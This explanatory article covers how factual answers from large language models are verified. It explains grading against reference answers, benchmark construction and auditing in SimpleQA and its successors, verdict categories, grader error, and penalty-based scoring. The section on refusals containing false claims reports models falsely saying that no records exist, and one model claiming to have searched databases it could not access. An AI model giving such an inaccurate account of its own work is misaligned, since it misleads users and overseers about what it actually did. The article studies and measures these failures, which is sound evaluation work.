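# Verifying general-knowledge answers from large language models: fact-checking methods and how they fail

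## What does it mean to verify a factual answer?

Verifying a factual answer from a language model means establishing whether the answer is true. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generates text from statistical patterns in a very large body of writing. It answers factual questions in much the same competent prose whether it is right or wrong. Researchers call many of the wrong answers hallucinations, a term with several competing definitions. Here it means a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Evaluators have several methods for catching hallucinations, but most of these methods fall slightly short of establishing that a statement is true.

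### How a model produces an answer

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the question and the text so far. The software picks one, usually a likely one, and the cycle repeats. The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across its training text. Later training makes the replies more helpful and accurate, but no step in the cycle looks up a fact. An answer that a model gives from its training alone, without search or supplied documents, is called a closed-book answer.

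Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that pretraining leads to errors even when the training text contains none. Models learn spelling and grammar reliably because these follow recurring patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues showed that the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models make few errors about capital cities, which occur many times in the text.

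Fluency, like correct spelling and grammar, is no evidence that an answer is true, because a model can write fluently about something on which it has no information. When Kalai and his co-authors asked three popular language model products what "PGGB" stands for, one gave a statistical bandwidth, another an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and the third a "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included an admission of ignorance.

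*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found in an experiment that confident wording made people less likely to detect errors in a model's explanation but barely changed how much they agreed with it or trusted it. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* cites an earlier finding that users are more confident in models' answers than the models' token probabilities warrant.

### Truth, faithfulness and support

An answer is true if it agrees with the world. It is faithful if it agrees with a document the user supplied. It has citation support if the cited page states or implies the claim it is cited for, whether or not that claim is true.

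George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943, and his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968, when he was 25. Suppose a user pastes in a magazine article that gives the birth date correctly but misprints the release as November 1969, and asks the model how old Harrison was when the album appeared.

| Answer and cited page | True? | Faithful to the article? | Supported by the cited page? |
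|---|---|---|---|
| "25", citing an encyclopaedia entry with the right dates | Yes | No | Yes |
| "25", citing a review that gives no dates | Yes | No | No |
| "26", citing the same encyclopaedia entry | No | Yes | No |
| "26", citing a fan page that copied the misprint | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row is a problem for anyone who checks answers by following links. The answer matches the article, the link works, and the page supports the claim, but the claim is wrong because Harrison was 25.

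The Harrison dates come from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which also provides a usable test for support. A source P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s". The paper deliberately keeps judgements of factuality out of this test and leaves source quality to a separate measure.

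In everyday cases, faithfulness and truth tend to fail together, so they are easy to confuse. The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates unfaithfulness with an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the regulator rejected it. The summary is both unfaithful to the article and false. Evaluators should test the property that matters for the task, such as faithfulness for a contract summary or truth for an answer to a general-knowledge question.

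### Four kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence is a reference answer, which the evaluator has fixed in advance as correct for a question. A grader, either a person or another language model, compares the model's answer with it. Because someone has to prepare the question and the reference beforehand, the method suits tests but can't check answers to questions that a user has just thought of. It shows at most that the answer agrees with the reference, so a model that repeats a mistake in the reference is marked correct.

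Without a reference answer, an evaluator can use retrieval, which means fetching documents, usually by web search, to write or check an answer. A checker here is an automatic system that judges a claim against such evidence, and a claim is one statement that can be true or false by itself. Long answers contain many claims, so checking starts with decomposition, which splits an answer into separate claims. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had models write about 1.3 million encyclopaedia articles from memory and audited them this way. Their checker extracted up to ten self-contained claims from an article and judged each one separately. It searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article could not influence the search. This procedure can show at most that the documents it found agree with a claim, so an error that has spread across the web can pass.

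The answer's own citations are a narrower form of documentary evidence, because the system being tested chose the pages. To check a citation, a person or program has to open the link and compare the page with the claim. Opening the link shows only that the page exists, and the comparison can at best establish citation support, meaning that the page supports the claim.

The remaining evidence is the model's behaviour when someone repeats the question. A consistency check consists of asking a model the same question several times and treating disagreement as a sign of error. It needs no reference and no documents, only access to the model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. At most one of those could be right, and anyone could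 see as much without knowing the date. (It is in autumn.)

Agreement between repeated answers shows much less than disagreement does. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, distinguish arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, from consistent errors caused by a common misconception in the training data. The second kind is a repeated confident error, meaning a wrong answer that a model gives with high probability each time someone asks. A consistency check can't detect these errors because the answers agree. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, accept that this limit would apply even to the honest models they hope for. If a model's wording perfectly reflected its internal state, "I am confident" would mean that it would probably give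 the same answer again, but that answer could still be false.

### Verdicts

A grader with a reference answer usually chooses one of three verdicts, which *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines as follows.

- **Correct:** the answer contains the whole reference answer and contradicts no part of it.
- **Incorrect:** the answer contradicts the reference in any way, even in a hedged aside.
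- **Not attempted:** the answer does not give the reference in full but contradicts nothing in it. In practice this is the verdict for an answer that commits to nothing, such as "I don't know".

One of their questions is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. Under the clause about hedging, a reply that names Weghorst but adds, with expressed doubt, that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too counts as incorrect. Yona and her co-authors reserve "hallucination" for errors that a model states without suitable qualification, so a hedged mistake can be an incorrect answer under the first scheme but not a hallucination under theirs.

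*AA-Omniscience*, a knowledge benchmark by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were wrong, partially correct or not attempted. A model that gets 40 questions out of 100 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30 has a hallucination rate of 30/60, or 50%, although only 30% of its responses were wrong.

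A checker that works from documents has a different set of verdicts: supported, contradicted, or no evidence found. The scheme goes back at least to *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 185,445 claims for checking against Wikipedia. An example from its instructions to annotators shows why the last two verdicts differ. The claim is "Shakira is Canadian", and the evidence describes her as a Colombian singer. Annotators had to answer that there was not enough information, because people can hold two citizenships and the evidence does not exclude a Canadian one.

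Unlike "false", which describes only a claim, "no evidence found" describes a claim together with a particular body of evidence, as *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) points out. It can therefore change when somebody adds a document, even if nothing in the world has changed. How a study counts claims without sufficient evidence can largely determine the error rate it reports. Of the claims that GPT-5-mini wrote about subjects with a Wikipedia article, Saeed and Razniewski's checker found 68.4% supported, 1.2% contradicted and 30.5% without sufficient evidence either way. Merging the last two groups would suggest that nearly a third of the claims are false, while ignoring the last group would suggest that almost none are. Neither conclusion is justified, because some unknown part of that 30.5% is wrong.

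Some researchers treat a lack of supporting evidence as refuting a claim. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) counts a claim as refuted if the evidence contradicts it or if a thorough search of the collection finds no support for it. This is reasonable where the collection ought to contain the fact. A complete list of Nobel laureates refutes the claim that someone missing from it won the prize, but the lack of any mention in a newspaper archive doesn't refute a claim about a man's childhood dog. Error rates from studies that count missing support as refutation are not comparable with those from studies that don't.

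Automatic checkers handle the third verdict, "not enough information", badly. Qiu and colleagues trained a small checker on examples in which that verdict always came with an empty placeholder instead of a document. The checker then recognised none of 54 human-validated cases in which the evidence was on topic but incomplete, and confidently returned "supported" or "refuted" instead. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in one recent fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. The experiment in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gave two language models acting as judges only evidence written for other claims. Out of 300 claims, one model still reached a definite verdict on 43, of which 27 matched the reference label, and the other on 21, of which 17 matched. The judges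 most likely drew on their training, in which case these verdicts were closed-book answers that only appeared to be based on the evidence.

### Missed errors and false alarms

Any check can miss an error, by passing a wrong answer, or raise a false alarm, by flagging a right one. The literature mostly calls these failures false negatives and false positives, but authors disagree about which is which. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) uses "positive" to mean that the check reported a hallucination, so a false alarm is a false positive. Wei and his co-authors call a false alarm a false negative.

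Whether a grader tends to miss errors or raise false alarms depends heavily on its instructions. Suppose the question asks for Australia's capital, the reference answer is "Canberra", and a model replies "Canberra, founded in 1913". The date is true but absent from the reference, so a grader told to check faithfulness to the reference flags the reply, while one told to check truth passes it. Valjakka and colleagues measured this effect on 300 answers from a small model, 153 of which a human annotator had judged wrong. When told to check faithfulness to the reference, GPT-5.4 caught every error but also flagged 144 of the 147 right answers. With instructions that separated "absent from the reference" from "contradicted or false", it flagged 40 right answers and missed 17 errors.

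A pass is also less reliable when more of the answers were wrong to begin with. For example, a check might miss 20% of wrong answers and flag 10% of right ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, 10 wrong and 855 right answers pass, so about 1% of the answers that pass are wrong. If 400 are wrong, 80 wrong and 540 right answers pass, so about 13% of the answers that pass are wrong. With 50 wrong answers, most of the flags are false alarms (95 of 135).

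### Which questions have a checkable answer

A question has a checkable answer when competent people with good sources would all give the same answer, and would still give it next year. To build a test from such questions, Wei and colleagues required each one to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time and was supported by a web page. They kept a question only if a second person, working independently, reached the same answer.

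Making a question more specific often removes its ambiguity. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" can be answered with "Chicago" or with the name of a law firm, so the question has to specify a city or a company. Jackson and colleagues turned "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" into a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Questions about facts that change need a date or another detail that fixes the time, such as the season in a question about a television character's partner. Otherwise the reference answer becomes outdated, and the grader marks up-to-date answers wrong.

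Rewording does not resolve a disagreement between sources. Wei and his co-authors found that two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve, so a grader that uses one site's date will reject an answer taken from the other. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) told annotators to mark a proposed reference answer "inaccurate" if reliable sources contradicted it, if no source supported it, or if sources disagreed. This rule is sensible for cleaning a test, where doubtful items can be removed, but the label would be inadequate for a user, who needs to know which of the three conditions applied.

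Some questions have a definite answer that nobody can look up, such as the birthday of a person who has never made it public. The reference answer to such a question can only be "I don't know."

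## How is a short answer graded against a reference answer?

Grading a short answer requires a reference answer and a rule for deciding whether a reply matches it. The simplest rule is exact match, which accepts a reply only if its text is the same as the reference. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested this rule on 141 answers that people had judged independently. Exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong answers, but it rejected 48 of the 115 right ones. Many of those 48 were paraphrases or valid alternatives missing from the reference list. A looser rule, which accepts any reply containing the reference, rejected only 19 right answers but accepted two wrong ones.

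Many newer benchmarks grade answers with a language model instead. Unlike exact match, a model can recognise that "sasha and malia obama" and "Malia Obama and Sasha Obama" are the same answer. Its verdict can still be wrong if the question or reference answer is faulty, or if the model compares the answers incorrectly.

### Building SimpleQA

Several later tests follow the design of SimpleQA, a benchmark that Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2024. It contains 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). OpenAI's paid annotators wrote and checked the questions in five steps.

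1. A trainer wrote a question with one lasting answer that people could already find by the end of 2023, and linked a web page supporting it.
2. The trainer read replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one reply was wrong.
3. ChatGPT screened the question for violations of the rules, such as a missing unit, and trainers revised the questions it flagged.
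4. A second trainer answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and said whether it had a single answer that would stay the same.
5. Wei and his co-authors dropped the question if the two answers differed, if the second trainer had doubts, or if all the sources came from one website.

The last condition is weaker than requiring two independent sources, because two websites can carry the same mistake if one copied it from the other. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, and fandom.com, which hosts encyclopaedias written by fans, was a source for 410.

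The grader was ChatGPT, prompted with a long set of instructions and worked examples. Wei and his co-authors read 300 graded replies, 100 for each of the three verdicts, and disagreed with the verdict on two of them.

### The 3% error estimate

To look for remaining errors, a third trainer answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions from the finished set. The grader marked 56 of these answers wrong, and the researchers examined each one.

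| Cause of the "incorrect" verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader rejected a right answer | 15 |
| The third trainer gave an incomplete answer, such as a year without the month | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted the source they had cited | 6 |
| The question or its reference answer was faulty | 28 |

The most common faults were ambiguous questions, sources that disagreed, and questions with more than one right answer. One question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether by road or by air. Another asked what year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition, where it appeared in both 2014 and 2015.

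Wei and colleagues estimated from the 28 faults that about 3% of SimpleQA is wrong. They examined only the answers that the grader marked wrong, so they would have missed a fault if the third trainer's answer differed from the reference and the grader passed it anyway. They would also have missed any mistake that all three trainers took from the same web page. The true rate could therefore be higher than they estimated. Chance adds further uncertainty, since 28 faults in a sample of 1,000 are compatible with a rate from about 2% to 4%.

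The third trainer's answers agreed with the reference about 959 times, and the grader wrongly rejected 15 of them, or around 1.6%. That is a somewhat higher error rate than two disagreements in 300. The 15 mistakes made up more than a quarter of the 56 "incorrect" verdicts because the trainer was so rarely wrong. Grader mistakes also make up a large share of the "incorrect" verdicts for a very good model. Even a model that knew every answer could lose around four percentage points to faulty questions and grader mistakes, so differences between models near the top of the scale mean little.

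*ListQA* (2026), a more recent benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, has a similar error rate. An audit of 481 questions found errors in 8 (1.7%), mostly because of ambiguous wording. The auditors compared each reference answer with the Wikipedia table it came from, so they would not have noticed an error in the table itself.

### Cleaning SimpleQA

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. Most of the questions they removed were not faulty.

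| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keeping one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Removing near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Removing questions whose source sites restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 |
| Balancing topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Removing non-numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,117 |
| Removing numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
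| Removing questions that every leading model answered correctly | 1,000 |

The near-duplicates included 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that had learned those dates well would have gained almost three percentage points from that subject alone. To find such groups, Haas and his co-authors used a program that scores how similar two questions are in meaning, then another that compares their words.

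The researchers then checked the 1,218 remaining reference answers against the linked pages and against the answers of several models with web search. They removed 101 non-numeric questions that were clearly ambiguous or had conflicting sources, and 44 numeric questions whose sources did not all give values within 5% of the reference. These 145 questions are 11.9% of the 1,218, about four times the 3% in OpenAI's estimate, and they don't include questions the researchers could fix by correcting the answer.

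The gap comes partly from what each study counted. OpenAI's audit could detect a disagreement between websites only if the third trainer happened to use a different website from the earlier trainers. Haas and colleagues deliberately searched for disagreements and removed any question whose disagreement they could not resolve, even if the reference answer might have been right. Some apparent conflicts may also have come from mistakes made by the models that searched the web.

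The other part comes from the earlier steps, which favoured questions that models got wrong. When several questions shared a source page, Haas and his co-authors chose at random among those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all failed, if there were any. They applied the same preference when removing near-duplicates and balancing topics. This tends to keep faulty questions, because a model that answers correctly is marked "incorrect" when the reference answer is false.

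Suppose that 30 of 1,000 questions have false reference answers, and that all three models fail those 30 along with 40% of the other 970 (388 questions). Keeping only the questions that all three failed leaves 418, so the faulty share rises from 3% to about 7% without any new mistakes. The real selection was milder because it only chose among similar questions, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Haas and his co-authors do not separate the two causes.

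A small audit in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) shows the same pattern. The auditor checked 50 questions from TriviaQA, an older trivia dataset. Models' answers had been marked correct on half of the questions and incorrect on the other half. Three of the reference answers were wrong, all for questions in the incorrect half.

Agreement between two annotators is also weaker evidence of a good question than it seems. *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 938 questions about Korean culture, modeled on SimpleQA. Annotators from two crowdsourcing companies checked each other's work, which eliminated 338 of the 1,501 draft questions. Expert reviewers then rejected 19.4% of the remaining questions. They found many that were unclear or had answers that change over time, problems the annotators had often overlooked. Two people can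 easily reach the same answer to an ambiguous question if they both read it in the most obvious way.

### Numbers

SimpleQA's original grading instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference for a paper's citation count was "120k", 124k and 115k were correct because both round to 120k, while 113k was incorrect. "Around 100k" was graded "not attempted", on the grounds that it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference.

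Under this rule, the tolerance depends on how the reference happens to be written. "120k" allows an error of several thousand, but "8,282" allows none. Sometimes the rule gives no clear verdict. For example, the reference answer for how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913 is 200, and a model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. If 200 has one significant figure, 180 rounds to it and is correct, but if it has three, 180 is wrong. When Haas and colleagues ran the grader repeatedly, its verdicts on this reply were among the most variable. The grader's instructions also contradicted the rule by accepting 1.75 metres for a height whose reference was 1.73.

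Haas and his co-authors replaced the rule with an acceptable range written into each numeric reference answer. As a guideline, counts up to 50 have to match exactly, numbers up to 10,000 may be off by about 1%, and larger numbers by about 5%. Quantities that are exact by nature, such as identifiers and mathematical constants, must also match exactly.

The ranges allow the grader to accept answers that most people would consider correct. One model answered that there were 8,333 UN Volunteers in 2019, while the reference answer was 8,282. The original grader marked this incorrect, but it is correct under the new range of 8,199 to 8,365. Another model gave the tenure of an Indian chief justice as one year and 162 days instead of 161, which depends on whether the last day is counted. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

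The wider ranges also make the grading less strict. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference is 2,111,578, but any answer from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 counts as correct. The range allows for disagreement between sources, but it also lets a model pass with a well-informed guess that is off by 100,000 visitors.

### Hedges, lists of guesses and corrections

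To find other answers that are hard to grade, Haas and colleagues collected answers from several models and had the original grader mark each one ten times with its randomness turned up. They then read the answers whose verdicts varied most.

Some of these replies were right but added information or corrected the question. One question asks who was governor of Assam from 16 February 1949 to 27 May 1949, with the reference answer Sri Prakasa. A model named him and added, correctly, that he had served until 27 May 1950. The question gives the wrong end year, but a grader looking for contradictions may mark the reply down. Under the revised instructions, the grader judges only the part that directly answers the question and ignores the rest unless it contradicts the reference.

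Other replies avoided the question without plainly refusing to answer. Asked how many years Burt, a character in the television series *Severance*, had worked in his department, a model replied that the show doesn't give an exact number but makes clear he had been there a very long time. The reference answer is 7. A grader could read the reply as an admission of ignorance or as a false claim that the number was never given. Haas and his co-authors added more examples of evasive replies to the grader's instructions so that it would consistently mark such replies as not attempted.

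The 2025 instructions also changed how replies that list several candidates are graded. In one worked example, a reply to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children gives three pairs of names, including the right pair, without choosing between them. This counted as incorrect under the 2024 instructions and counts as not attempted under the 2025 ones. A reply that does settle on a final answer is graded on that answer. The stated aim is to keep models from gaining anything by listing guesses. The 2024 rule already did this and was harsher, because the 2025 rule gives a list of guesses the same grade as "I don't know".

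When a model offers only one candidate answer, expressing doubt does not change the grade under either set of instructions. A reply that gives the right names is still correct if it adds "I'm not sure", and a wrong name is still incorrect. The grade therefore does not reflect whether the model's stated confidence was appropriate.

### Refusals that contain a false claim

SimpleQA defines a reply as "not attempted" if it neither gives the reference answer nor contradicts it. Ko and colleagues found that graders applied this label too readily, which obscured three kinds of failure.

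- **False refusals:** asked who was the first non-Italian to receive the International Puccini Award, a model replied that a lack of clear records made it difficult to give the name. The records exist, and the answer is the Korean soprano Sumi Jo.
- **Irrelevant answers:** asked for the courtesy name of the painter Jeong Seon, whom the question described without naming, a model wrote about a different painter and gave no courtesy name.
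- **Gibberish:** asked which piece the pianist Seong-jin Cho had played to win the Chopin competition, a model produced a garbled mixture of languages.

Ko and his co-authors added counterexamples to the instructions so the grader would mark all three as incorrect. On replies from one Korean model, the grader's agreement with human experts about which replies were incorrect and which were not attempted rose from 75.27% to 97.58%. The improvement might be smaller for models that fail in other ways.

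The distinction between refusals and false refusals matters because a user who believes a false claim that "no clear records exist" may stop searching, whereas "I don't know" describes only the model's own knowledge. SimpleQA Verified is more lenient and treats "I cannot find any information" as not attempted. In one of its examples, the model replies that it could not find a Colombian footballer named Juan Guzmán in the databases it had access to. If the model was answering without tools, as in the benchmark's main evaluation, it had no databases to search, so its account of the search was also false.

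The same reply can therefore get a different verdict on each benchmark.

| Reply | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | KoSimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "115k", when the reference is 120k | Correct | Incorrect (range 118k to 122k) | Incorrect (same range) |
| Three pairs of names, one of them right, with no final choice | Incorrect | Not attempted | Not attempted by example, incorrect by rule |
| "I don't know their names, and such records are usually hidden" | Not attempted | Not attempted | Incorrect |

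KoSimpleQA has a split entry because its grading instructions are inconsistent. They keep SimpleQA Verified's example with three pairs of names but add a rule that any reply containing speculation is incorrect. Such wording can change verdicts, so results from two benchmarks are comparable only if their graders followed the same instructions.

### FACTS Parametric

Cheng and colleagues put the human check later when they built FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of their leaderboard. The set has 2,104 questions on subjects many users ask about. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, wrote a provisional answer to each candidate question, and the researchers kept the question if a Wikipedia page among the search results supported the answer. Five other models then tried each remaining question without search. If any of them matched Gemini's answer, the researchers discarded the question as too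 easy.

Like the selection in SimpleQA Verified, this selection favours questions whose reference answers are false, because the five models' answers are unlikely to match a false provisional answer. The check by three human annotators therefore had to come after the selection. The annotators had to search the wider web, and a question was dropped unless they found a Wikipedia page that confirmed its answer. If one of them proposed a correction, a new annotator decided on the final version.

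SimpleQA's second trainer worked without seeing the first answer, but these annotators saw both the provisional answer and a supporting link. Confirming an answer is easier than finding one, and someone who has seen a plausible answer may search less hard for another. Agreement among three people who saw the same suggestion is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three who worked independently.

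The grader for FACTS Parametric has a fourth verdict, "unknown", for cases where it is unclear whether the reply and the reference agree. The researchers found that this made the grader more accurate, presumably because doubtful cases no longer had to go into one of the other categories. However, the main score is the percentage of replies marked correct, so an "unknown" counts against the model. When Feng and colleagues' earlier graders gave a similar verdict, "cannot judge", between 79% and 89% of the answers were right. If the same is true of FACTS Parametric, its scores are slightly too low.

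Gemini 2.5 Pro grades every reply three times, and the final score is the average. Averaging reduces random variation, such as the changing verdicts on Cannon's 180 stars, but it does not remove a mistake the grader makes every time. Cheng and colleagues also tried a panel of three models from different companies, which ranked the tested models in the same order. A panel protects against the quirks of a single grader, but not against errors in the reference, which all its members use.

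### What a match does not establish

A grader that compares a reply with a reference checks only what the reference covers. According to one reply in the SimpleQA Verified examples, organisers shortened a Cape Town cycle race to 103 kilometres in 1989 because of extreme heat. The reference is 105 kilometres, with a range from 103 to 107, so the reply is correct. The grader has no information about the heat and is instructed to ignore it, so it would give the same verdict even if the explanation were invented. Exact match would reject this reply, but only because it rejects every reply that contains additional words.

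Human annotators also often grade only the answer and ignore any additional claims. *SMILE* (2025), a study of automatic grading, told its annotators to label a reply "clearly correct" if it answered the question, even if the additional information might not be factual. In its example, a model correctly identifies a drink as Coca-Cola and adds claims about its sales and number of flavours. A grader can therefore agree perfectly with human labels and still pass replies that contain false statements.

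High agreement between a model and human graders is also weak evidence that the reference is correct. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people and a model graded 400 short answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the model scored 0.97 with one person and 0.93 with the other, and the two people scored 0.95 with each other. Because all three used the same references, these scores show that a model can compare answers with references about as well as a person can, but not that the references were right.

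When reference answers are old or incomplete, a mismatch is much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong than a match is that it is right. Feng and colleagues had people look up the facts for 400 answers to older test questions. The answers already had labels based on references, and the team estimated that about 30% of those labelled incorrect were factually right, while about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong. They reduced the problem with a grader that accepts answers matching the reference and checks the rest against retrieved evidence, though plain comparison was still more accurate when the references were complete and current.

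A model that gives a correct short answer may still get the same fact wrong in a longer text. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 small models questions one at a time, then in groups of five within a single request. Almost all the models did better on the separate questions. Within the combined requests, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth.

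## How should a wrong answer count against an admission of ignorance?

To rank models, evaluators have to combine the verdicts "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted" into one number, so they must decide how much worse a wrong answer is than "I don't know". That decision can change which model ranks first.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the percentage of all questions answered correctly, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. For example, a model that picks a random date for a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point it could not earn by declining. Kalai and colleagues proved that declining is never a model's best option, whatever information it has, on any test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else.

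They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini answered 16.0%. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions and declined 2.6%, whereas GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers to 20.8% and declined 63.2%. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower the first time because it declined more often, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

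### SimpleQA's F-score

Wei and colleagues gave SimpleQA a score that takes some account of wrong answers. The F-score is the harmonic mean of two percentages: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of the questions the model attempted. (A harmonic mean is an average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers.) With c correct answers, i incorrect answers and n questions not attempted, it works out as

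F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

A wrong answer adds 2 to the F-score's denominator and a declined question adds 1, so a wrong answer lowers the score more. A model that attempts every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that is right on 80% of its attempts gets the same score if it answers about 18% of all questions correctly.

The F-score has a loophole, which Kalai pointed out to Wei and his co-authors. Their paper shows that a model always gains, on average, by guessing when it has a better than 50% chance of being right. The formula also rewards guesses that are much less likely to be right. Attempting one more question adds 1 to the score's denominator whatever the result, and 2 to its numerator if the answer is right. A guess with probability q of being right therefore raises the expected score whenever q is greater than F/2, half the model's current score. A model with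 an F-score of 35% gains, on average, from any guess with a better than 17.5% chance of being right.

### Penalty scores

The alternative that Wei and colleagues describe gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a question not attempted and −p for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is

q − p(1 − q)

This is greater than zero, the score for declining, when q is greater than p/(1 + p). Answering is therefore better than declining above 50% confidence with a penalty of 1, above 75% with a penalty of 3, and above 90% with a penalty of 9. The first version of Kalai's paper mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. Some school exams have used the same idea, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

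Haas and colleagues' 2025 results for SimpleQA Verified show how much the choice matters. The first four columns below come from their reported figures, either directly or by subtraction, and the last two come from the penalty formula. All figures are per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Score, p = 1 | Score, p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 | 11.7 | −75.5 |
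| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | 34.9 | −28.2 | −153.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 | 2.9 | −29.7 |

GPT-4o beats Claude Opus 4 on F-score, but it falls 31 points behind if each wrong answer cancels out one right answer (a penalty of 1). It stays ahead only if the penalty is below about a third. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered far more questions correctly than either and still leads with a penalty of 1, but Claude Opus 4 overtakes it once the penalty exceeds about 1.3. With a penalty of 3, a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would beat all three. However, the models were not told about a penalty, and they might have declined to answer more often if they had been.

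No single penalty for wrong answers is right for every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. Jackson and colleagues built it at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. The original version, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models cannot use search and are told to answer only if they are confident and to decline rather than give a wrong answer.

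The grader can also mark an answer partially correct if it is accurate but not precise enough. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong. The net score, which Jackson and his co-authors called the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

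The AA-Omniscience Index runs from −100 to 100, and partial answers and refusals count as zero. Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8.

The benchmark's hallucination rate, by contrast, is the number of wrong answers as a share of non-correct responses only, so it estimates how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at launch, 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%. These figures imply that about 22% of all its responses were wrong, which is more than it got right.

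Version 1.1, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models therefore score lower on it, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' page of current results, also compares scores on public questions with scores on those the company keeps private. Models could have learned the answers to public questions in training, but across 86 models the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

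Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its responses were wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of non-correct responses that were wrong answers, is therefore about 57% (12 of 21), though rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere between 51% and 63%. If each wrong answer lost 9 points instead of 1, the same responses would score about −29, below the 0 it would get by declining every question, although it might decline more often if told about the higher penalty.

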